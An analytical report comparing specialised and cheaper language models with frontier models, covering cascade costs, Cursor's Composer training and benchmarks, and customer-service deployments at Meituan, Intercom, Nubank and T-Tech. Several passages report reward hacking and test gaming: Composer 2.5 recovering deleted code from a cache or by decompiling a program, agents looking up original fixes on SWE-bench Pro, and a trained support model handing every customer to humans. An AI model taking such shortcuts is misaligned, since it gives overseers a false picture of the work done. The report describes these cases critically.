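The formula leaves out the cost of deciding what to escalate. If a frontier model checks every answer at 5 cents each, the average cost rises to 12 cents. The formula also assumes that the check catches every failure. Suppose the small model fails on 30% of requests, the large model never fails, and an undetected failure costs $2. The table shows how costs change as the check misses more failures, assuming it is free and never rejects a good answer.

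| Failures caught | Requests escalated | Model cost | Undetected failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 7 cents | 0% | 7 cents |
| Two-thirds | 20% | 5 cents | 10% | 25 cents |
| One-third | 10% | 3 cents | 20% | 43 cents |

A worse check lowers the model bill, so a company that watches only the bill would think the system had improved. In this example, the check must catch at least 76% of failures for the cascade to beat the large model alone. Real large models also fail, especially on the difficult requests that escalate, so the first row is optimistic.

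A coding agent can escalate when the tests fail. In customer service, a malformed call or an error message may reveal a problem, but a valid call for the wrong refund gives no such sign. Suvarna and colleagues found that small models tend to be overconfident, so the small model can't be relied on to notice the mistake. Escalation also comes too late if the harness has already sent the money. A safer cascade would check the proposed call before carrying it out, just as the harness could already check for the customer's confirmation.

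### Switching models in the middle of a task

The formula omits a cost of switching models partway through an agent's task. Providers often store the results of processing a conversation and charge less to reuse them at the next step. Singhal (2026), in *Why model routing must be in the harness*, points out that switching loses this discount, because the new model has to process the whole conversation.

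Suppose an agent has built up 100,000 tokens of input. The large model costs $5 per million input tokens and the cheap one costs $1, both with a 90% discount for stored input. Ignoring output and any new input, another step with the large model costs 5 cents. The first step with the cheap model costs 10 cents because it has no stored input yet, and each later step costs 1 cent. Switching saves money only if the cheap model handles at least three steps in a row. If the large model's stored results have expired by the time the agent switches back, its next step costs 50 cents.

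Singhal's company, Factory, reports that routing cut the cost of its coding agent, Droid, by 58% without lowering quality. Singhal argues that only the harness has the information needed to judge when switching models is worth the cost. A subagent such as Terminus-4B largely avoids the switching cost, because it starts with its own short input and the main agent's conversation stays with the main model.

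### A banking experiment

A company can also adapt a cheaper model to a job by changing its instructions, without further training. Nambiar (2026) tested this on a banking benchmark in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*. The same prompt can leave different models prone to different mistakes, so Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success on tasks held back for the final test, at three budget settings, and reports matching the frontier model for 7% of its inference cost.

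The figure excludes developers' time, which matters at low volumes. If the frontier model costs 20 cents per task, the cheaper set-up saves 18.6 cents, so it takes about 54,000 tasks to recover $10,000 of development.

To use this method, developers also need to tell successful runs from failed ones, so that they know which mistakes the new instructions should prevent. A benchmark comes with an answer key, but a bank would have to pay staff to review conversations or build a reliable automatic check. Complaints alone would miss mistakes that customers didn't notice.

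## Specialised coding models in commercial use

Some companies that sell coding agents now train their own models to run them. The best documented is Composer, which Cursor sells inside its programming product for far less than most frontier models cost. Composer is specialised but not small. Cursor made Composer 2, released in March 2026, by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 520 gigabytes.

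### How Cursor trained Composer 2

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's research team trained Composer 2. The team started with Kimi K2.5, chosen partly because it predicted Cursor's own code well and ran efficiently. They continued its pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, on mostly code data. They then gave it a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks, followed by a long run of reinforcement learning.

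The team tested whether the extra pretraining helped reinforcement learning on a mid-sized model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. They gave three copies different amounts of pretraining on code, then the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Copies with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher reward afterwards. This is useful because loss takes much less compute to measure than the result of a full training run. However, the team tested only three copies of one model. They also stopped every run after the same number of steps, and longer reinforcement learning might have closed the gap.

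During reinforcement learning, the model worked in Cursor's own harness, where it read and edited files, ran commands and searched code with the same tools that customers' agents use. The team ran a second copy of Cursor's servers so that the tools would behave as they do in the product. They rewarded correct code and penalised bad habits, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. At one point during training, the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, so the team adjusted the rewards.

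They also dropped the usual division by the group's standard deviation when comparing attempts. Suppose four attempts all solve the task, but one is slightly wordy and scores 0.98 instead of 1. Its advantage would be −1.73 with the division, as bad as if it had scored zero, but only −0.015 without it.

Another term in the reward discourages wasted effort, measured by a weighted total x of tokens, tool calls and turns:

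penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q set how quickly the penalty levels off. With k = 1 and q = ½, for example, going from 0 to 3 units of effort adds 2 to the penalty, but going from 99 to 102 adds only 0.3. The model therefore learns to be quick on easy tasks without giving up early on hard ones.

On easier terminal tasks, specialised training made Tmax-9B succeed more often but did not increase the number of tasks it could solve at all. Composer 2 succeeded more often as reinforcement learning progressed, and the number of tasks it could solve also increased.

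The table compares Composer 2 with its base model and two frontier models of the time. Where there are two figures, the first comes from Cursor's harness and the second from the model's developer. The exception is Opus on Terminal-Bench, where the first figure comes from the official leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% | 65.1% / 73.0% | 47.3% / 50.8% |
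| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | 75.8% / 77.8% | 58.0% / 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% / 75.1% |

Composer 2 has the same size and design as Kimi K2.5, so the difference in their scores comes from training. Composer 2 scores 25 points higher on Cursor's own test and 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, its lead is nearly 9 points when Kimi runs in Cursor's harness, but less than one point using the score Moonshot reports for Kimi. Part of the improvement may come from Composer learning to use Cursor's tools.

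### CursorBench

Cursor built CursorBench from its engineers' real work sessions. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. The instructions are shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. In one task, an engineer complains that a program reports failure even though its second and third attempts succeeded, and asks the agent to check the logs and fix it. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the cause is a fault in the tool that translates the code before it runs.

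CursorBench's tasks probably resemble professional programming more closely than those in public benchmarks do. But Cursor chose the tasks, wrote the grading rules, picked a base model that predicted Cursor's own code well, and trained Composer in the harness used for the test. Customers who work as Cursor's engineers do should get similar results, but a bank with decades-old code in another language may not. Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench scores, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so they aren't independent confirmation.

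Composer seems to have been better suited to the original mix of tasks than to a later revision. When Cursor added problems on following instructions and advanced tool use in version 3.2, Composer 2.5's score fell from 63.2% to 56.1%. That 7.1-point drop was the largest of any model listed on both leaderboards. GPT-5.5 lost up to 5.9 points, depending on its reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost at most 2.7.

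Private tests can leak too. The technical report presents CursorBench as free of contamination, but Cursor later disclosed that an old copy of its codebase had accidentally gone into the training data for Grok 4.5, a model it had helped train. Cursor doesn't know how much this raised Grok's score.

### Composer 2.5

Two months after Composer 2, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which was trained further from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the new model was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rewrite it so that the program's tests pass. The model sometimes avoided this work. It once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing code.

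Cursor also used self-distillation to correct individual tool calls. For example, when the model requested a tool that didn't exist, the hint was a list of the available tools. Cursor doesn't report how much this reduced bad calls.

The scores below are from Cursor's *Composer* page. The scores for Opus and GPT-5.5 on the two public tests are their developers' own.

| Test | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
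|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| CursorBench 3.1, rivals at highest effort | 63.2% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| CursorBench 3.1, rivals at default effort | 63.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% |

Composer scores about the same as Opus on all three tests and about the same as GPT-5.5 on two of them. On the third, Terminal-Bench, it trails GPT-5.5 by 13.4 points and fails nearly twice as many tasks.

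An outside ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026), placed the model third with 62 points, behind Opus 4.7 with 66 and GPT-5.5 with 65, both at high effort. Composer 2.5 cost $0.07 per task, against $4.10 for Opus and $4.82 for GPT-5.5. It scored 14 points higher than Composer 2, almost entirely because its result on a set of hard SWE-bench Pro problems rose from 12% to 47%. Its Terminal-Bench score rose only from 64% to 66%.

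SWE-bench Pro scores can be misleading when an agent can look up the original fix. DoNews' *Cursor研究发现编程AI在基准测试中频繁“作弊”*, a machine-written news brief, summarises a study in which Cursor blocked access to the web and to the project's saved history. With access blocked, Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0% and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 19.

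The price of 7 cents per task applies to the standard version, which costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. By default, customers get a version that finishes about 30% sooner but costs six times as much, or 44 cents per task in Artificial Analysis' tests. Both are much cheaper than the frontier agents in the ranking, but customers who keep the default save much less than they would with the standard version.

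### Composer at the end of 2026

Composer 2.5 had no direct successor by early December 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and the Cursor product was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product kept the harness that had made it popular. In the forum thread *Please release Composer 3 soon*, customers worried that the company would drop Composer. An apparent staff member replied that Grok and Composer were in different size classes and that the company still planned new models of Composer's size.

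Cursor's July leaderboard for CursorBench 3.2 shows how Composer compared with newer models.

| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 70.5% | $17.32 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 70.0% | $8.23 |
| Grok 4.5, high | 66.7% | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62.8% | $2.55 |
| Kimi K3, max | 60.8% | $2.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 56.8% | $0.82 |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | $0.44 |
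| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium | 47.7% | $0.39 |

Composer scored about 14 points below the best model but, at 44 cents, was cheaper than anything else with a similar score. Luna matched Composer's score for about twice the price. However, the 44 cents appears to be based on Composer's standard price. The default version costs six times as much, or about $2.60, which would be more than three times Luna's price.

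Opus 5 on its low setting costs $2.11 more per task than Composer and scores 6.7 points higher. If the scores are treated as success rates, Opus is the better choice once a failed task costs more than about $31 (2.11 ÷ 0.067). That is about half an hour of work for a programmer who costs $60 an hour.

Frontier models have since moved further ahead. Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% on the same test, according to tbreak. Composer 2.5 is about 18 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, though their scores come from different versions of the test.

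### The "browser" comparison

A coding task that cost just over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone cost only $1,339 with Composer and Claude Opus 4.8 together. This comparison is often repeated as evidence for cheap coding models. 凤凰网科技's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, gives these costs but wrongly says that the agents were building a web browser.

In January 2026, Cursor had a group of agents build a browser using OpenAI's models (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). The costs come from a separate experiment in July, described in Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, in which Cursor's agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code, tests or internet access. Cursor then tested their database on millions of queries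 with known answers.

In Cursor's agent swarm, planner agents split the job of building a database into pieces, and worker agents wrote the code. After four hours, the databases built by the four main combinations of models answered between 73% and 85% of the queries correctly, and all four eventually reached 100%. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the total costs from Cursor's chart.

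| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | $20,057 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |

Comparing runs with the same planner but different workers is fairer than the popular comparison, which changes both. Replacing Opus workers with Composer cut the total cost by 74%, and replacing Fable workers with Composer cut it by 89%. Cursor informally graded the runs that used only Opus or only Fable, so these comparisons assume similar quality. Grok 4.5 did the job alone for $589 more than the cheapest combination, so a buyer could get most of the saving by choosing a cheaper frontier model.

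The workers cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the run with Opus and Composer. The number of tokens appears to have mattered at least as much as the price per token, although The Decoder attributes the difference almost entirely to price. According to its figures, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens in total, and the run with Opus and Composer used 2.6 billion. Lin reports that workers accounted for at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so the GPT-5.5 workers must have used between four and eight times as many tokens as the Composer workers, at three to six times the average price. The number of tokens may depend on how each planner divided up the job.

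The planner also affected how much work was left for the workers. Fable's planning cost slightly less than Opus's, but its Composer workers used several times as many tokens, which made the run about $900 more expensive. Even in the cheapest run, about two-thirds of the money went to the frontier planner and only $411 to the workers.

The experiment supports using a cheaper model for work that a frontier model has already broken into clear instructions. It is weaker evidence for specialised training, because no run paired the same planner with Kimi K2.5 or another cheap general model, and none used Composer alone. Cursor also appears to have reported only one run of each combination. The job was unusually easy to specify and check, since SQLite has a thorough manual and a huge set of tests. The models had probably also been trained on its public source code.

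### Other coding models

A model trained for coding isn't necessarily the best choice for every part of a coding job. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* reports that, in the earlier browser project, Cursor found the general GPT-5.2 better at planning than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for coding. GPT-5.2 was also newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation.

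Moonshot sells its own coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code. On CursorBench 3.1, Cursor reports 31.9% for Kimi K2.5, 47.6% for the later K2.6 and 52.7% for K2.7 Code. Composer 2.5, which Cursor trained from K2.5, reached 63.2%. Cursor's training therefore raised the score more than Moonshot's two later releases did, at least on Cursor's own test. But on version 3.2, Moonshot's newer general model, Kimi K3, beat Composer by 4.7 points and K2.7 Code by 11.1. K3 cost six times as much per task as Composer, so Composer remained better value for many jobs.

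Cursor has more recently worked on larger and broader models. Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, was the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor's help. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that the model was trained on science, engineering and mathematics as well as code, and that its developers also intended it for office work. Its successor, Grok 4.6, costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, so customers who might otherwise buy a specialised model can afford a near-frontier general one.

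### Why Composer says little about small models

Composer shows that specialised training can bring a large open-weight model close to the frontier on coding, but not how close the same training would bring a small one. Composer's active parameters alone number more than three times the usual limit for a small model. Cursor used a mid-sized model to study the effect of pretraining, but reported only that model's loss and reward, which can't be compared with Composer's benchmark scores.

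The training was also far more extensive than the fine-tuning most companies could afford. Cursor says that its own additional training accounted for 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5, nearly six times as much as Moonshot used to train the base model. Cursor also had hundreds of thousands of virtual machines for practice tasks, and it uses customers' reactions to improve the model, sometimes releasing several updates in a day. A company that trains a 4-billion-parameter model on a few thousand examples has none of these advantages.

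Composer's low price doesn't mean the model is small. Like other mixture-of-experts models, it needs less computation than its total size suggests. Cursor also sets the price and sells the model only inside its own product, so the price may include a discount to attract customers. Cursor and SpaceXAI are training the company's next, "significantly larger" model from scratch, with ten times as much computation as Composer 2.5 used.

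## Customer-service models compared in live use

The customer-service software company Intercom, the Brazilian bank Nubank and Meituan have each replaced a frontier model with an open-weight one and published results from real customers. Their models are mid-sized or larger. A fourth company, T-Tech, trained a small model to take over routine work from its support staff.

### How Meituan trained its replacement

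Meituan's Keeta service delivers food in Brazil, Hong Kong, Saudi Arabia and four other Gulf states. Its support agent ran on GPT-5.4 and handled complaints such as missing items, cold food and late deliveries. Jiang and colleagues set out to replace GPT-5.4 with a specialised version of Gemma-4-31B, a mid-sized open-weight model.

They began with supervised fine-tuning on about 15,000 of the existing agent's conversations, after removing those with language errors or actions that contradicted the order record. One kind of request made up 37.8% of an early sample, so they spread the examples as evenly as they could across regions and kinds of request. They also used a model to add warmer wording from human agents' replies without changing what the agent did.

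The new model then served some customers while GPT-5.4 served the rest. Each round of improvement had five steps:

1. An outside frontier model screens the new model's conversations for possible mistakes and analyses the most suspicious ones. A separate reviewer checks each verdict against company policy, and only confirmed mistakes go further.
2. The frontier model works out whether the fault lies with the new model or with a policy, a tool, the harness or the inspection itself. Engineers fix the other causes, and only the new model's own mistakes become training data.
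3. Software cuts the conversation at the new model's first wrong decision. GPT-5.6 Sol writes the smallest correction that would fix it, and an independent check accepts or rejects the correction.
4. The new model makes that decision again and learns from a frozen copy of itself that has also read the diagnosis and the correction. This is self-distillation, which Cursor also used for Composer 2.5.
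5. The updated model works through 559 simulated cases. A program checks the results, and the frontier model inspects the conversations. If the combined score is no lower than the previous version's, the update goes to customers, and a person decides whether to keep it.

A correction can use only information the model had at the time. Suppose a tool result showed that the courier had not picked up an order, and the model's reply to the customer was that the restaurant was still preparing the food. The correction may remove that unsupported claim, but it can't add a status that became available later.

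One customer's complaint shows why the second step matters. The customer had paid for desserts, but the order was never confirmed. The agent looked up an order from a different restaurant, delivered three days earlier, and showed it again after the customer pointed out the mistake. The conversation ended with a transfer to a human agent before anyone had checked the right order. But the tool that identifies the current order had also returned the old one, so training the model on this case without fixing the tool could teach it to work around a software fault.

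### Results over five rounds

The first version in the table had received only supervised fine-tuning. Satisfaction is the share of customer ratings of four or five stars, compared with GPT-5.4's share over the same dates.

| Version | Dates in 2026 | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed bad cases | Satisfaction against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 July–11 August | 93.0% | 6.42% | −4.6 points |
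| 1 | 11–18 August | 93.1% | 4.35% | −8.0 points |
| 2 | 18–27 August | 94.6% | 4.72% | −4.9 points |
| 3 | 27 August–4 September | 95.3% | 4.47% | −3.1 points |
| 4 | 10–24 September | 95.2% | 4.11% | +0.3 points |
| 5 | 5–15 October | 94.1% | 1.97% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 96.8% | 4.60% | – |

Supervised fine-tuning raised Gemma's pass rate on simulated cases from 79.0% to 93.0%, but did not make it good enough to replace GPT-5.4. The fine-tuned model had more bad cases than either the original Gemma (5.59%) or GPT-5.4, and customers were less satisfied with it than with GPT-5.4 (p = 0.03).

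The next version had a third fewer bad cases, yet it did even worse with customers. Between versions 1 and 4, the satisfaction gap narrowed by more than eight points, while the rate of bad cases hardly changed. Either that rate is a poor guide to customer satisfaction, or there were too few ratings to measure satisfaction reliably. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ratings were scarce in the early periods.

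The final result is described as parity because the 1.7-point lead over GPT-5.4 in satisfaction has a p-value of 0.47. This implies a 95% interval from about 3 points below GPT-5.4 to 6 points above it, so the test rules out a large loss of satisfaction but not a small one.

In the simulated cases, the final version of the new model failed 33 tasks and GPT-5.4 failed 18. Inspectors confirmed 11 bad cases for the new model and about 26 for GPT-5.4. If the models were equally good, a gap as large as the first would arise about 3% of the time, and one as large as the second about 1%. The new model is therefore probably worse on the simulated tasks and better on the inspected cases, although the two models' combined scores are nearly equal.

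The strength may come partly from the training, because the model learned to avoid the mistakes that this inspection procedure finds and was then scored by the same procedure. GPT-5.4 had no such training. Jiang and colleagues also chose the final version from four that they had tested on the same 559 cases, which probably inflates its score a little.

The published results also don't establish that the model meets Meituan's own definition of a replacement, which requires adequate quality in every operating context. The paper doesn't specify how much loss of quality the company would tolerate, and its main results are averages. In the final period, the new model led by 5.9 points on complaints about food quality but trailed by 3.3 on refunds and compensation. There were too few ratings in each category to be sure of either difference, but a wrong tool call on a refund directly costs money.

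### Newer models and failed training methods

Jiang and colleagues also ran several other general models through the simulated cases. None had any extra training for the job.

| Model | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| Meituan's final version | 94.1% | 1.97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.3% | 6.44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93.7% | 4.97% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.6% | 5.55% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.1% | 9.17% |

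The specialised model clearly beat Qwen3.8-27B, a model of similar size. Its advantage over the other three was mainly in bad cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within about two cases of the specialised model on tasks completed, with no specialised training. A company would have to compare the prices of these models before deciding that its own was worth building.

None of the newer models tested was a flagship. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the corrections, was not scored, so Meituan's results don't show how far the new model trails the best frontier models of October 2026. The agent's instructions may also have suited GPT-5.4 better than the newer models, because it had been the live model.

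The last round of training used only 280 corrected decisions, and two better-known methods failed on them. Supervised fine-tuning made the model call tools without stopping, and the researchers abandoned it after one test case. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the correction to its original mistake, produced a model that handed customers to a human agent in its first reply and passed 15.1% of the simulated cases.

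It still had a bad-case rate of 1.88%, slightly lower than that of the version Meituan used, because an agent that hands every customer over to human staff has few chances to make a mistake. A company that tracked only confirmed mistakes could have chosen it instead.

The paper attributes the failures to the small number of examples, since supervised fine-tuning had worked with about fifty times as many. The settings may also have contributed. The paper reports one result for each failed method, and Joshi and colleagues showed that a poorly chosen learning rate can do a lot of damage. Jiang and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning because most customers leave no rating, and those who do may be rating the courier or the food.

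### What the 70.5% saving includes

Sending all traffic to the new model cuts the serving cost per order by 70.5%, and sending half cuts it by 35.8%. The cost of running the model alone falls by 92.8%. These figures imply that about 76 cents of every dollar previously spent on serving went to GPT-5.4, and 24 cents went to machines that Meituan needs with either model. Running the new model instead costs about 5.5 cents, which brings the total to 29.5 cents.

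The calculation covers GPT-5.4's fees, the processors that run the new model and the fixed machine cost. It excludes the cost of using the frontier model to inspect conversations, diagnose mistakes and write corrections. It also excludes research, storage, network traffic and extra operations staff. The true saving is therefore smaller, but the paper doesn't give the figures needed to calculate it.

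The new model's median reply was 27.7% faster than GPT-5.4's, but its average reply was only 18.4% faster, so a few of its replies were probably very slow.

### Intercom's Fin Apex

Intercom sells Fin, an agent that answers customers on behalf of other businesses. In March 2026, the company replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0, which had written most of Fin's answers, with its own model, Fin Apex 1.0. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* says the new model runs nearly all English chat and email conversations.

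VentureBeat published the company's comparison with frontier models.

| Model | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| Fin Apex 1.0 | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.6% |

Intercom advertises this on Fin's website as a "2.8% higher resolution rate", which is the same two-point gap expressed as a relative increase (73.1 ÷ 71.1). Fin handles at least two million conversations a week, so two points would mean at least 40,000 more resolved each week. Intercom charges 99 cents per resolution, so it would earn about $2 million more a year in fees. Intercom also says that running Apex costs about a fifth as much as using a frontier model, but it did not lower its price, so it keeps the saving.

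VentureBeat describes the resolution rate as the share of customer problems that Fin solves fully without human help. Intercom's help and pricing pages use a looser definition, which counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. A customer who gives up can therefore count as a success, and Intercom earns a fee for every conversation it counts as resolved. Its announcement of Apex doesn't say whether the comparison with other models used the same rule. A post by its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, which Daily AI News reproduces, says the result comes from six months of tests in live use. Neither account gives the number of conversations or explains how Intercom divided them between models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap might be due to chance.

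The 73.1% is also higher than Fin's 67% average across its customers at the time. The tests may have covered an easier mix of conversations, or the average may give more weight to small businesses.

One large gaming company's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% when it switched from Sonnet 4.0 to Apex, reducing its share of unresolved problems by 22%. Sonnet 4.0 is an older model, so switching to any newer model might have produced some of that gain. In Intercom's comparison with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5, the share of unresolved problems was 7% lower with Apex, at 26.9% instead of 28.9%.

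Intercom told VentureBeat that Apex has "hundreds of billions of parameters", though VentureBeat calls the model small. Intercom built it by further training a large open-weight model, which it won't name, on Fin's past conversations. This training included reinforcement learning based on whether the customer's problem was resolved. Like Composer, Apex is evidence for specialised training rather than for small models.

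Intercom uses smaller models for narrower jobs within Fin. According to Fin, a 14-billion-parameter model summarises the customer's problem before the system searches for an answer. Much smaller text classifiers identify the language and decide when to involve a human agent. Bronsdon (2026), in *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen*, reports that the company had been spending $250,000 a month on GPT for the summaries alone. Fin says its summariser saves 12.5% compared with frontier models. If that percentage applies to the summary bill, the saving is about $31,000 a month, far less than the $250,000 in Bronsdon's title.

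A model that writes the answers can also be much smaller than Apex. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and Evanini) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that answers banking questions. The model was trained on 143 million tokens to cite its sources and to decline questions when it should.

### Apex 2.0

Intercom, now called Fin, has since released Apex 2.0, and reports that it produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer invented statements than Apex 1.0. Apex 2.0 has a stronger base model as well as new training data, so the gain can't be credited to specialised training alone. The 8.6% increase also doesn't mean that the resolution rate rose from 73.1% to 79.4%. Confirmed resolutions probably exclude customers who left without saying whether the answer helped, and the 73.1% may include them. Fin doesn't directly compare Apex 2.0 with a frontier model.

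Fin does give a comparison for Apex for Procedures, a separate model for requests that take several steps. This model achieved 15% more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5, the best frontier model Fin tested. Fin doesn't list the others, so it is unclear whether it tested the most capable ones. This comparison is more relevant to tool calls than the one for Apex 1.0, because that model mostly wrote answers from a business's help pages.

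Fin's telephone agent also improved when it switched from a general model to a lighter version of Apex. CX Today's *Fin Launches Fin Voice 2 With 24.5% Higher Resolution Rates* attributes the improvement to the change of model, but the company had released a new version of the whole product, so other changes may have contributed.

Intercom opened access to Apex in April 2026, so other developers can now test it themselves (The Letter Two, *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform*, 2026). That June, Salesforce agreed to buy the business for $3.6 billion (Deutscher, *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B*, 2026). The price covers a product and its customers as well as the models, so it is weak evidence of how much the specialised training is worth.

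### Nubank's general model

Nubank's card agent helps customers with problems such as a missing or damaged card, and it ran on GPT-5.2. Alcobaça and colleagues tried 29 set-ups of open-weight models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mid-sized model with 10 billion active parameters. These are its average failure rates in simulation, before the researchers adapted its instructions:

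| Part of the job | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering details from the customer | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Reissuing a card correctly | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Retrieving the necessary information | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

The researchers then revised Qwen's instructions, mainly to fix its failure to retrieve information, and tested it on real customers. The self-service rate, the share of sessions in which the customer finished without asking for a human agent, rose by 8.82 percentage points (95% interval 7.95 to 9.69). The 95th-percentile reply time fell by a quarter.

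Qwen raised self-service without significantly changing customers' willingness to recommend the service, which Nubank measures by subtracting the percentage of critics from the percentage of enthusiasts. That score fell by 1.2 points, with an interval from a loss of 4.0 to a gain of 1.6. This second measure matters because a company can usually improve one by sacrificing the other, as Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. For instance, an agent that hands every difficult case to a person will please more customers but serve fewer of them on its own.

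Nubank reports no fine-tuning of Qwen, so Qwen's success isn't evidence for specialised training. A more likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 gave up on or transferred too many cases. It left more than a third of the simulated conversations incomplete, and an earlier revision of its instructions had cut unnecessary transfers from 22.4% to 16.0% in simulation. A newer frontier model, or further revision of GPT-5.2's instructions, might have achieved much of the same gain.

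An earlier live test at Nubank supports the view that instructions and tools matter a great deal. The bank replaced its card-delivery agent with the broader card agent, and both appear to have used GPT-5.2. Self-service rose by 4.9 points and the recommendation score by 36.7. The redesign improved customers' opinion of the service far more than the later change of model did.

Model size may not have been decisive either. In the simulations, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters, failed to reissue a card correctly 14.0% of the time and to complete the conversation 17.6% of the time. Both rates were lower than those of GPT-5.2 and the larger Qwen, though Nubank didn't try the model on real customers.

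OpenAI says that Gradient Labs, which builds agents for banks, is moving a large part of its work to GPT-5.4 mini and nano, two cheap general models, to reduce costs. They reply within half a second, which is fast enough for telephone calls. OpenAI sells both models, and its account is a customer's endorsement rather than a controlled comparison.

### Selective automation at T-Tech

Of the four experiments, only T-Tech's included a small model. The company's support staff chat with customers while working through procedures on screen, such as checking an account or updating its details. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained Qwen2.5-7B to do some of this work.

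The model was fine-tuned on records of what staff did at each step, so that it could predict the next action from a text description of the screen and the last 30 messages. It then suggested actions to staff, who accepted or corrected them. Staff accepted 86.7% of its suggested clicks but only 50.8% of its suggested messages. Of the rejections, 37.2% reflected a staff member's preference or an optional step rather than an error by the model.

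The researchers used these decisions to train a second model, the critic, to estimate whether a proposed action is correct. In the final stage, the system carries out an important action only if the critic's score is high enough. Otherwise a member of staff takes over, and the model can resume where they leave off. Small models tend to be overconfident about their own work, and the separate critic partly solves this problem. The actions it approved were correct 3.8 percentage points more often than those approved by a method based on the model's own confidence.

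Borovkov and colleagues compared the main model, which has 7 billion parameters, with frontier models only on past records. It chose the same kind of action as the staff 79.2% of the time, compared with 47.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and 35.0% for its own untrained version. Training accounts for all of the small model's lead, but the frontier models had only a single prompt and no description of the company's full procedures. They may also have lost marks for choosing a valid action that differed from the one on record. The researchers accept that the result doesn't show that the small model is better in general.

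In live use, the system was compared with staff working alone and with a scripted chatbot, based on the average time staff spent per customer.

| Comparison | Customers per group | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff working alone | 15,500 | 227 seconds | 139 seconds | 39% |
| Scripted chatbot | 77,000 | 125 seconds | 105 seconds | 16% |
| Same system, with staff confirming the last step | 17,000 | 188 seconds | 150 seconds | 20% |

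The paper gives the last reduction as 25%, but the times it reports imply 20%. Staff scored how correctly each case was resolved without knowing which system had handled it, and their scores did not differ significantly between systems in any of the three comparisons.

The model handled 45% of sessions from start to finish. That figure includes sessions in which the customer stopped replying, so some of those customers may have given up. The paper is inconsistent about how much the model does alone. According to its system description, the critic approves messages, but according to its ethics statement, a person must approve every one.

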